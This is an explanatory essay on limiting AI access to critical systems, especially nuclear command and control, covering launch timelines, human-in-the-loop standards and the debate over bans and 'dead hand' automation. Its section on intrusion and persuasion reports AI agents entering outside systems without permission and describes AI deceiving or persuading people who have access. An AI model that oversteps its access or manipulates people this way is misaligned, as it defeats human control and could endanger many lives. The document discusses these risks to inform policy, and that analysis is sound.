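# Limiting AI access to critical systems, from civilian infrastructure to nuclear command

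## What it means to limit AI access, and how nuclear command works

Limiting AI access to critical systems is a safety policy in which governments, armed forces and infrastructure operators decide in advance what AI may do with the systems they run. They may bar it from some functions entirely. A critical system is one whose failure or misuse could quickly cause mass death or the loss of an essential service. Power grids, water supplies, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) all qualify. NC3 consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold orders. Nuclear command draws most of the attention because an error there could kill millions of people in about an hour, and missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

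### The basic logic

AI systems can fail because of faulty design, data unlike anything in their training, tampering by an attacker, unintended aims learned in training, or deliberate misuse. Engineers cannot yet rule out any of these. Whatever the cause, a system can do harm only through the things it can reach, so a chatbot with no link to a dam cannot open the floodgates. The proposal is therefore to keep AI away from the most dangerous systems while its reliability remains unproven, and to reconsider if better evidence arrives.

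Limiting AI access is a near-term measure because it does not require first working out how to make AI trustworthy. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, sorts such arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence that a capable system will behave well even where it could do damage, and researchers cannot yet reliably provide that evidence. Access limits rely mainly on control, which means that safeguards around the system prevent the damage, whatever the system would otherwise do. These safeguards are separate networks, permissions, staff procedures and physical switches, all of which predate modern AI.

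A limit of this kind also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to connect the AI. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues generally that organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI should first present evidence that their activities keep risks below an acceptable threshold. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) rules out, under any circumstances, systems whose malfunction could cause widespread loss of life, and calls for an end to existing deployments of them. The near-term proposal is less strict than the catalog, since good enough evidence could lift the limit.

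How well an access limit contains harm depends on how thoroughly people have traced what an AI system can affect. Cutting AI off from nuclear command, for example, does not address the risks from military AI used elsewhere. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* describes how AI outside nuclear weapon systems can still push a crisis towards nuclear use. Faster conventional operations may leave leaders less time to think, and autonomous weapons that could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces may make that opponent doubt it could retaliate after a first strike.

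### Which systems are critical

Lawmakers and researchers define critical systems differently. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) labels whole sectors "security-critical": civilian nuclear power, aviation, life-sciences research with dangerous dual uses, and the development of the most advanced AI.

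The component test, which judges each system by what happens if it fails, works better for setting access limits. A power company's billing software belongs to a critical sector, but electricity still reaches customers if it fails. Billing software that shares a network with the turbine controls is an exception, so operators have to trace each system's connections as well as its function.

### Read, advise, act

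AI access to a system means permission to read its data, advise its operators, or act on it.

| Level of access | Power grid | Missile-warning centre |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A model receives a copy of substation measurements for a study of past faults | A model searches stored satellite data for old test launches |
| Advise | A model flags a line close to overload and proposes a remedy to the control room | A model gives analysts a probability that a heat source is a missile |
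| Act | A model opens a breaker and cuts supply to a district | A model issues an attack warning to commanders without an analyst's approval |

The same software could appear in any row. The rows differ in the software's permissions and often in its wiring. For example, a one-way data link lets a model read data from a system but gives it no way to send anything back.

The US Department of Defense already uses a similar scheme. Its 2022 strategy for joining up its command networks, JADC2, has three pillars called "sense", "make sense" and "act". According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI belongs mainly to "make sense", where it takes in and analyses information to speed up a commander's decisions. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command into the same architecture. AI access to American nuclear command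 is therefore most likely to take the form of advice to commanders.

The levels do not rank neatly by danger. Advising a president on whether missiles are on their way matters far more than directly controlling the air conditioning in the bunker. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes plans for AI-driven sensor fusion, which merges data from many radars and satellites into one picture. The software would also decide which sensor tracks which object. This is "act" access only to the sensors, but it would shape everything the analysts later see.

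### Kinds of AI

SIPRI (2024) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as computational methods that let machines perform tasks such as recognising patterns, processing language or taking action. A ban on AI so defined would cover software that nuclear forces have long relied on, so anyone drafting a limit has to say which technologies it includes.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as sounding an alarm when a reading passes a threshold. SIPRI notes that elements of nuclear command have long included it. Engineers can trace why a rule fired, which makes errors easier to find, but errors still happen. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American warning systems to display a nonexistent Soviet attack.

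Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. A classifier trained on infrared images might learn to tell a rocket plume from a forest fire without anyone writing down the difference. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the main worry about neural networks, the layered models behind most current machine learning: they do not recognise patterns as people do, so it is hard to understand how they reached a decision, and the decision may not be repeatable. Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) adds that developers would largely have to simulate the training data, because there is no record of nuclear exchanges. A plume classifier can still learn from real launches, since countries test missiles often, but a model that judges whether a large attack is under way has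 no real examples to learn from.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are machine-learning systems that generate text. A command centre might use one to summarise intelligence reports or draft a briefing. European Leadership Network (2025) singles out deep-learning models, including language models, as a concern for nuclear command. A polished summary can leave out the one report that would have raised doubt, and the reader cannot easily tell that it is missing.

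An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools to run programs, send messages or change settings. A person has to act on a plain language model's output before it has any effect, whereas an agent's output can itself be a command. Giving an agent a tool therefore gives it "act" access to whatever that tool controls.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) observes that risks may differ with the type of AI tool, and some proposed limits already target one type. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* asks the US government to forbid the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in licensing civilian reactors. It argues that language models make frequent errors and that even small ones can compromise safety thresholds. Although licensing is paperwork and does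 not directly control a reactor, the proposal treats using AI for it as dangerous because engineers build and run reactors according to the conclusions reached in licensing.

### How nuclear command works

The fullest public accounts of nuclear command describe the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, the US architecture comprises 250 separate ground, air and space systems. These systems must meet two competing demands, which Hays calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order. Only the president has the authority to give it, and although advisers may object, the president needs nobody's agreement.

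Much of the work of planning a nuclear strike takes place years before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that planners choose targets, match weapons to them, put the plans through legal review and condense the result into a short menu of strike options. A military aide carries the menu in a briefcase called the "football" wherever the president goes.

The times below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which reconstructs the response to a Russian missile attack with a flight time of about 30 minutes. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a critic of the system.

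| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellite | 0 to 1 | 1 minute |
| First assessment | 1 to 4 | 3 minutes |
| Conference and briefing | 4 to 10 | 6 minutes |
| Decision | 10 to 17 | 7 minutes |
| Authentication | 17 to 17.5 | 30 seconds |
| Transmission of the order | 18 to 20 | 2 minutes |
| Crews verify the order and prepare | 20 to 22 | 2 minutes |
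| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 minutes |
| Russian warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 | |

**Detection.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The data goes at once to several centres, among them NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ballistic missiles are easier to detect than stealthy cruise missiles, which Blair expected to go unnoticed for their whole flight if fired from submarines near the coast.

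**Assessment.** Within four minutes of the launch, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, lists the checks against a false alarm. Human analysts interpret the data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Two independent sources using different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must register the event, a requirement called dual phenomenology. Participants in a conference then compare the evidence.

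The radar half of that check comes late. Knight-Boyle reports that ground radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes into their flight. Blair puts radar confirmation between minutes 10 and 15. By then the president has been on the line for some time and is already weighing a response, which may be due just two minutes later.

**Conference.** If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat, the options and their consequences, chiefly the number of civilians each option would kill. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that this briefing may last 30 seconds in the worst cases, and that key advisers often failed to join in time during exercises and real incidents. Once the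 president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the emergency conference becomes a formal "decision conference", which the Pentagon command centre runs.

**Decision.** The president can pick a prepared option, ask planners for a new one if time allows, or wait. Estimates of the time available vary widely. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, gives the president two to three minutes at best. Blair's 2018 estimate was six minutes or less, close to the seven in his later timeline. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate brief on launch authority, cites analysts who say under ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank, gives a maximum of twelve. All of these estimates assume that the incoming missiles take half an hour to arrive, but they allow different amounts of time for checking the warning beforehand and getting U.S. missiles out of their silos afterwards.

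**Authentication.** The president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and the command centre checks it. The code proves who is speaking but does not unlock any weapon.

**Transmission.** The command centre turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. It goes directly to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, as well as to the commanders above them.

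**Launch.** Crews compare the message with sealed codes from a safe. Ten officers, working in five pairs, look after each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Knight-Boyle notes that two pairs turning their keys are enough to fire them, even if the other six officers refuse. Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch after receiving the order, and bombers take hours. Crews can recall a bomber, but nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

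A submarine close to the coast could halve the flight time, and some regional or hypersonic weapons would leave only minutes. Most imaginable crises would leave far more time. Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, rather than the president being carried from warning to launch as if on a conveyor belt. A nuclear strike is one possible outcome of this process, not the default. They think leaders would have to decide within minutes only if a massive attack looked likely to destroy American nuclear forces or the means of commanding them, which they consider extremely unlikely. Even then, submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

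Blair accepted that presidents may wait. But he argued that, in practice, officers rehearse the response to an apparent attack as a script in which everyone expects the president to authorise retaliation at once. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that commanders had never accepted, at the operational level, the official policy of absorbing a first wave. Butler was describing the Cold War, but Blair maintained that exercises still worked that way. The two accounts are compatible because the seven-minute decision is a rare extreme, but the United States built the system and trains its crews for it.

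Launch under attack means firing after warning of an attack but before it lands. Usage varies, and Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and keeps "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Debate about automation in this sequence uses terms from conventional weapons, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) sets out. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. In the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human operator selects specific targets and authorises the attack on them. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person can step in to stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts without any human involvement.

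A power grid contains all three arrangements. An operator who must approve a switching plan before it takes effect is in the loop. An operator who watches automatic controls adjust voltage, and can override them, is on the loop. A protective relay that trips a breaker within a fraction of a second of a short circuit leaves people out of the loop by design, because no person could react before the equipment burned. The terms describe the person's role regardless of how sophisticated the machine is, so they apply even to these relays, which need no machine learning.

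The Soviet "dead hand" is the usual example of the out-of-the-loop arrangement for nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The example is imperfect because, by most accounts, the version the Soviet Union put into service left a final step to officers in a bunker, which would place them in the loop, though far from the country's leaders.

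Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear use, but the Arms Control Association reports that they have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI tools in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's definition covers only the moment of authorisation, so a president who approves a strike satisfies it even if software produced the warning, ranked the options and wrote the briefing. Chatham House warns that the people in charge may lack the time or information to challenge a model's mistake.

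Effective human control is the more demanding standard, because it requires that the person have the information, time and authority to reach a different decision from the machine's. American presidents have the authority, but the timeline shows that they might have very little time. Whether they would have the information depends on details that the phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify. For example, the radar data at minute ten is supposed to check the satellite data, but analysts might receive it either separately or only after the same AI has merged the two.

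## Deciding whether to limit access: the arguments for and against

Advocates of access limits rest their case on three premises:

1. An error in some critical systems could kill a great many people, and nobody could undo it.
2. Engineers cannot reliably predict when or how an AI system will fail.
3. Banning AI from a small number of uses gives up little of value.

They conclude that governments and operators should ban AI from those uses, at least until engineers can predict its failures much better. Some critics dispute one of the three premises, while others accept them all but doubt that a ban would achieve anything.

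### The argument for limits

Irreversibility sets nuclear weapons apart from other fields in which fast automated systems have gone wrong. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered in a way that a bombed city could not. Irreversibility is a weaker argument for limiting access to civilian infrastructure, because a grid operator can restore power after a mistaken shutdown, although people may die in the meantime.

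In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Chaudhry and Klein (2023) attribute AI's unpredictability to the scarcity of real training data and the opacity of advanced models. They add that with missiles minutes away, officers would have no time to check a model's conclusion by other means. They also warn of "artificial escalation", in which two rival states' AI systems react to each other's moves and escalate a conflict without human judgement. AI has become far more capable since 2023, but developers still have no real large-scale attack to test a model on.

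In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former US officials who worked on nuclear arms control, Chris McGuire states the third premise plainly. He argues that the United States gives up little by reserving the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The president has a very stressful few minutes, and the country already has plans for an attack that kills its leaders. A wider ban would give up more, however. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly improve warning and detection. Pranay Vaddi, the other official, suggests that AI might let the United States keep fewer warheads by helping conventional weapons destroy targets that planners now reserve for nuclear ones.

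As a rough calculation, a ban is worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the yearly probability of mistaken nuclear war that the AI adds, *H* is the harm such a war would do, and *B* is the yearly benefit of using the AI, measured in the same units as *H*. If a war would kill 100 million people, an added probability of one in a million amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Operating experience could never rule out a probability that small, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about three million years without a failure. Simulated trials run faster, but any errors in the simulation carry over to the results. If *B* is close to zero, a ban is worth having even when *p* is tiny. But if the AI prevented more mistakes than it caused, *p* would be negative and a ban would do harm.

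### Who makes it

Chaudhry and Klein wrote their brief for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. They ask the US government to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk areas of military decision-making. They also want human control at each step of a nuclear decision, because they doubt that a person who comes in only at the end can prevent escalation.

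The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is broader and vaguer. Campaigners launched it in September 2025, ahead of the UN General Assembly, and its signatories include Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some employees of leading AI companies. It urges governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It doesn't specify any red lines, but according to Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, the organisers' question-and-answer document gives examples, including barring AI from nuclear command and control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a follow-up by one of the organisations behind the Call, adds autonomous control of critical infrastructure to these examples.

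Arms-control groups have proposed more specific limits. Kimball (2026), executive director of the Arms Control Association, proposed two in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, an address to an assembly of Nobel laureates. AI used for early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and no AI-assisted software would select nuclear targets, either for peacetime war plans or once a nuclear war has started. These limits go well beyond McGuire's, which covers only the first decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters because several of the objections to limits work only against a wide ban.

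### Would any government hand over a launch decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that a ban on AI launch decisions guards against something no government would do. Political leaders do not give away a decision this grave, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power with a machine. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. Armed forces also have little practical reason to want AI in that role. They need it to find and hit thousands of moving targets, as US and Israeli forces did in the 2026 war with Iran, whereas nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen long in advance. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

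It therefore dismisses such bans as "purely symbolic" and says they distract from three ways in which AI already makes war more likely. States race to build AI because they fear that if they fall behind, they will never catch up. Leaders misjudge their rivals' strength because they can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. And AI-enabled guidance lets hypersonic gliders manoeuvre around sensors, which could leave a president less than ten minutes to decide.

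People who have worked on nuclear policy share some of this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), who ran arms control at the State Department, calls the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi affirming human control over nuclear use "low-hanging fruit". He worries more about conventional war, where AI built to win the battle might recommend striking a command post that also controls nuclear forces. The other side could conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are taking "a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

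But the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its partly automated "dead hand", so it's too strong to say that no government would consider automation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly argues from the logic of deterrence that the less sure a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. We can infer little about how such a state would act from the political confidence of American and Chinese leaders.

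Schwartz and Horowitz identify another motive, which is to make threats believable. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel, because the other driver then knows that he is the only one who can still swerve. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on one sample of British members of parliament and two of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. All three studies gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that left the launch to people, although the results were somewhat inconsistent. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real crisis, and they strongly advise against building such systems. Still, a leader who wanted to take territory could see an advantage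 in having one.

The objection also barely addresses AI that warns or advises. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that this integration is happening without the safeguards to manage it. AI Frontiers anticipates this concern and argues that no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice, but a false warning could still mislead a president who rejected every recommendation.

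Budgets, procurement records and exercises would show whether any nuclear-armed state is automating steps close to launch. If none is, a launch ban would prevent little, though states would also give up little by agreeing to one, since AI Frontiers' own evidence suggests that armed forces do not want the capability. It is harder to find out whether diplomats who negotiate such a ban would otherwise have spent the time on hypersonic weapons. The objection is a reason not to make a launch ban the only policy on AI and nuclear risk. It is much weaker against limits on warning and targeting software, which armed forces have practical reasons to adopt.

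### Safer warning

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. Horowitz recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly decided that the system was at fault and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Supporters of AI in early warning can reasonably argue that if software could find such a fault first, it would be better not to depend on an officer to catch it.

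*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI might reduce false alarms. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the recorded signatures of known missiles. Software could also monitor the sensors and flag readings that suggest broken equipment, which has caused several nuclear false alarms.

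AI might also help before any missile is launched. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962 at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing what the photographs implied. O'Brien thinks software that connected such evidence quickly would be invaluable, though he firmly opposes letting a computer decide on nuclear use.

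Ford also argues that critics should compare AI advice with what a president has now, a short list of options and a few minutes to choose. If the president wanted to spare a particular target, staff would struggle to work out a new plan and estimate its casualties in time. AI could do that, and Ford thinks this might leave more room for moral judgement. The broader idea is that faster processing gives leaders more time and so makes nuclear relations more stable. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) calls this very much a minority view.

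The usual reply is that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means. Agahi notes that AI may identify a missile well and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. She warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence, citing the conventional strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people.

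The president may not get the time that AI saves. Commanders could instead use it to run operations faster, which Kimball fears would leave people less able to oversee both the plans and the decisions.

Horowitz expects the balance of risk to change as a technology matures. In an early "hype" period, people believe a tool is better than it is, so they stop looking for its errors. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the tool has improved but users still distrust it and miss out on its benefits. Early-warning AI could pass through both periods. A future officer in Petrov's role who had watched the software perform well for years might accept its one disastrous mistake, or the armed forces might have cut the role. Horowitz also points out that an enemy might hack or deceive the software.

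A warning system must avoid missing real attacks as well as raising false alarms. Software that discards more false tracks may also discard a real missile, so developers have to choose how to trade one error against the other. A lower false-alarm rate alone therefore does not show that a system is safer.

The best evidence would come from trials in which experienced analysts judged recorded launches and simulated attacks, some with the AI and some without. Researchers would need to count both false alarms and missed attacks, include data that an adversary had tampered with, and examine what analysts did when the AI was wrong. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in nuclear command.

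If such trials went well, they would make a strong case against excluding AI from warning systems altogether. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article by the security scholar Herbert Lin, likewise describes possible benefits from uses such as predictive maintenance, but warns of risks inherent in machine learning. However, a tool that finds a broken sensor does not need the power to alert commanders by itself, let alone to launch anything, so its success would not justify lifting a ban on those functions.

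### Rivals and the American "dead hand"

A state that limits its own AI may worry about an opponent that does not. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the best-known version of this argument in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons are shrinking the time the United States has to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces, which they call "attack-time compression". If an enemy believed it could strike before the president gave an order, the threat of retaliation might no longer deter it.

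Lowther and McGiffin consider three remedies before turning to AI. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and retaliate afterwards. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station weapons close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. The fourth option is an automated response, in which the president would decide in advance how to answer different kinds of attack, and AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They concede that AI is "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can the board game Go.

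The proposal drew mostly criticism. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) remarked on its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Lowther replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was one of four options. He also objected that sceptics expect perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes under stress. He would require AI to have layers of safeguards like those that have so far protected the world from human error.

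*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) later set out a fuller design. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system speeds up warning and shows the president the earlier choice. In automatic mode, the system matches the attack to the nearest scenario and itself authorises the response chosen for it. To deter an enemy during a crisis, a president could use the steering-wheel tactic by switching the system to automatic and telling the enemy.

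To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different design would assess the same data, and a person would step in if they disagreed. The protection depends on whether the algorithms fail independently. If three algorithms each make a particular error once in a thousand cases, and their errors are unrelated, all three will make it together once in a billion cases. But if all three learned from the same simulated attacks, a flaw in the simulation could cause the same error in all of them, and they could be wrong together almost once in a thousand cases.

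O'Brien disputes that the United States has the problem this is meant to solve. Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so he thinks it would give leaders more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach the inland headquarters of Strategic Command. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but that was also true during the Cold War. American missile submarines at sea would survive any of these attacks.

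His account of Avangard seems to contradict AI Frontiers, which says that gliders cut decision time to single-digit minutes, but the two describe different moments. A glider is launched on a large rocket, and satellites can detect the rocket's heat soon after launch, so leaders would know early that something was coming. They would not know its target until late, because the glider flies low, where radar is slow to pick it up, and changes course. A hypersonic cruise missile is a worse case. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who says that one might arrive six minutes after launch.

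O'Brien also objects that automation would work worst when it was most needed. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. The system would have to infer an attack from missing and misleading data, unlike a Go program, which always has complete information about the board. He prefers mobile command posts, backup communications and the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. Submarines could also carry sealed letters telling their crews what to do if the government is destroyed.

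McGuire doubts that the United States would gain anything by automating part of its command, as Russia did. He thinks Russia did this because it did not trust its people to carry out an order, especially after an attack on its leaders. American officers train extensively to carry out the president's order, so he sees no "dead hand gap" to close.

A rival's automated launch system could still give it leverage in a crisis, as the British experiments suggest, and could start a war by accident. Neither danger goes away if the United States builds one too. A rival would gain much more from AI that could find American submarines, because those submarines guarantee retaliation. McGuire is "profoundly worried" about this over the next five to ten years, while Vaddi does not think it is close. So a country can safely give up automated launch even if its rivals do not, as long as enough of its forces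 would survive an attack and could still receive orders. It has more reason to insist that rivals accept the same terms before it limits AI for surveillance, which makes verifying compliance important.

Classified studies and exercises could answer better than public argument whether American forces would survive. If they would not, Lowther and McGiffin's concern would deserve more weight, although sturdier forces would still be an alternative to automation. Limits on using AI after nuclear war has begun are more contested. Ford sees some logic in letting AI find and destroy an enemy's remaining weapons in an all-out war, when speed matters more than almost anything else, and McGuire expects that people would delegate many decisions by then. A rule that covers only the first use of nuclear weapons does not settle how AI may be used afterward.

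### Access by intrusion or persuasion

Without enforcement, a ban on AI access to a system may not keep an AI out. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer entered outside systems without permission. An AI might also reach a critical system by persuading or deceiving someone who has access.

The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports the concern that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to judge the other government's role. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists the experts' proposals: put nuclear systems off limits, require human control of consequential cyberattacks, and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Proposing a hotline implies that the prohibitions will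 sometimes fail.

The possibility of intrusion is a reason to build stronger barriers. Kimball's warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority, so breaking into it would not be enough to launch a missile. Limits also give attackers fewer targets, since each AI system that operators connect to nuclear command adds one. Chaudhry and Klein warn that attackers could also corrupt such a system's training data. Vaddi thinks scholars may have concentrated too much on these cyber risks, given how limited AI's role in nuclear decision support still is. His point is fair as long as that role stays limited.

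Persuasion is harder to guard against because technical barriers may not protect the person it targets. Chaudhry and Klein mention that people in the nuclear chain of command could be deceived or blackmailed. AI-generated material can also affect a crisis without reaching any official network. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online. McGuire answers that AI can also identify fakes, and that it isn't clear which side will benefit more. In a crisis, though, a fake would need to fool people for only a few minutes to do harm.

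Defenders could test the objection by having capable AI agents attack copies of the protected networks, under strict containment, and by checking whether staff would break a rule when an AI gave them a convincing reason. If the barriers held, the objection would apply only to bans without technical enforcement. If agents kept getting through even well-built barriers, the objection would apply to access limits of every kind, and governments would have to restrict the development or release of the AI itself.

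### False confidence and delay

Some of the sharpest critics of existing limits want stronger ones. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". A government that has promised to keep a person in the loop may believe, or tell its public, that it has dealt with the problem.

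The wording of governments' promises on human control of nuclear weapons gives grounds for concern. As the Arms Control Association documents, the United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement omits "informing", which could cover warning, analysis and advice.

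A narrow limit, such as a ban on AI launch decisions, may also make existing nuclear policy look more acceptable than it is. The president would still have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. These changes would give leaders more time to decide, whether or not AI was involved.

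Recent US policy gives some evidence that modest limits can lead to stronger ones. McGuire recalls proposing a statement on AI and nuclear decisions at the White House in mid-2021, when Defense Department officials found the idea strange. A commitment appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Biden–Xi statement followed two years later. Congress then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the earlier pledges, perhaps by requiring a person to take part in decisions the president has delegated to commanders. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the commitment and kept the word "informing".

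The international record is less encouraging. Kimball says the original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons that the published version omits. He also says the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to carry out their pledges.

What governments do after making pledges would show whether the pledges help or hinder. If they change procedures, review their systems or publish rules for particular uses, the pledge was probably a first step. If they spend years adding AI to nuclear command without new safeguards, the worry about false confidence would look justified. Governments can reduce that risk by writing limits that name a function, a level of access and a date for review. A legislature can ask more definite questions about a rule that no AI may select nuclear targets than about a promise of "meaningful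 human control". Russia has opposed putting that phrase into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

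## Choosing which nuclear command functions to close to AI

A limit that names particular functions requires someone to go through nuclear command job by job and ask what AI would do there. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin gives six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes would do little damage.
- Businesses already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
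- People can check the output against known facts.
- The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
- An independent safeguard could contain the worst failure.

Lin does not combine these into a score, because they measure different things, but a use that meets more of them has a stronger case. Hays sorts uses into high, medium and low risk according to what a failure could lead to. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing intelligence imagery with AI, worries more about combinations of tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that errors can spread between tools that look harmless individually.

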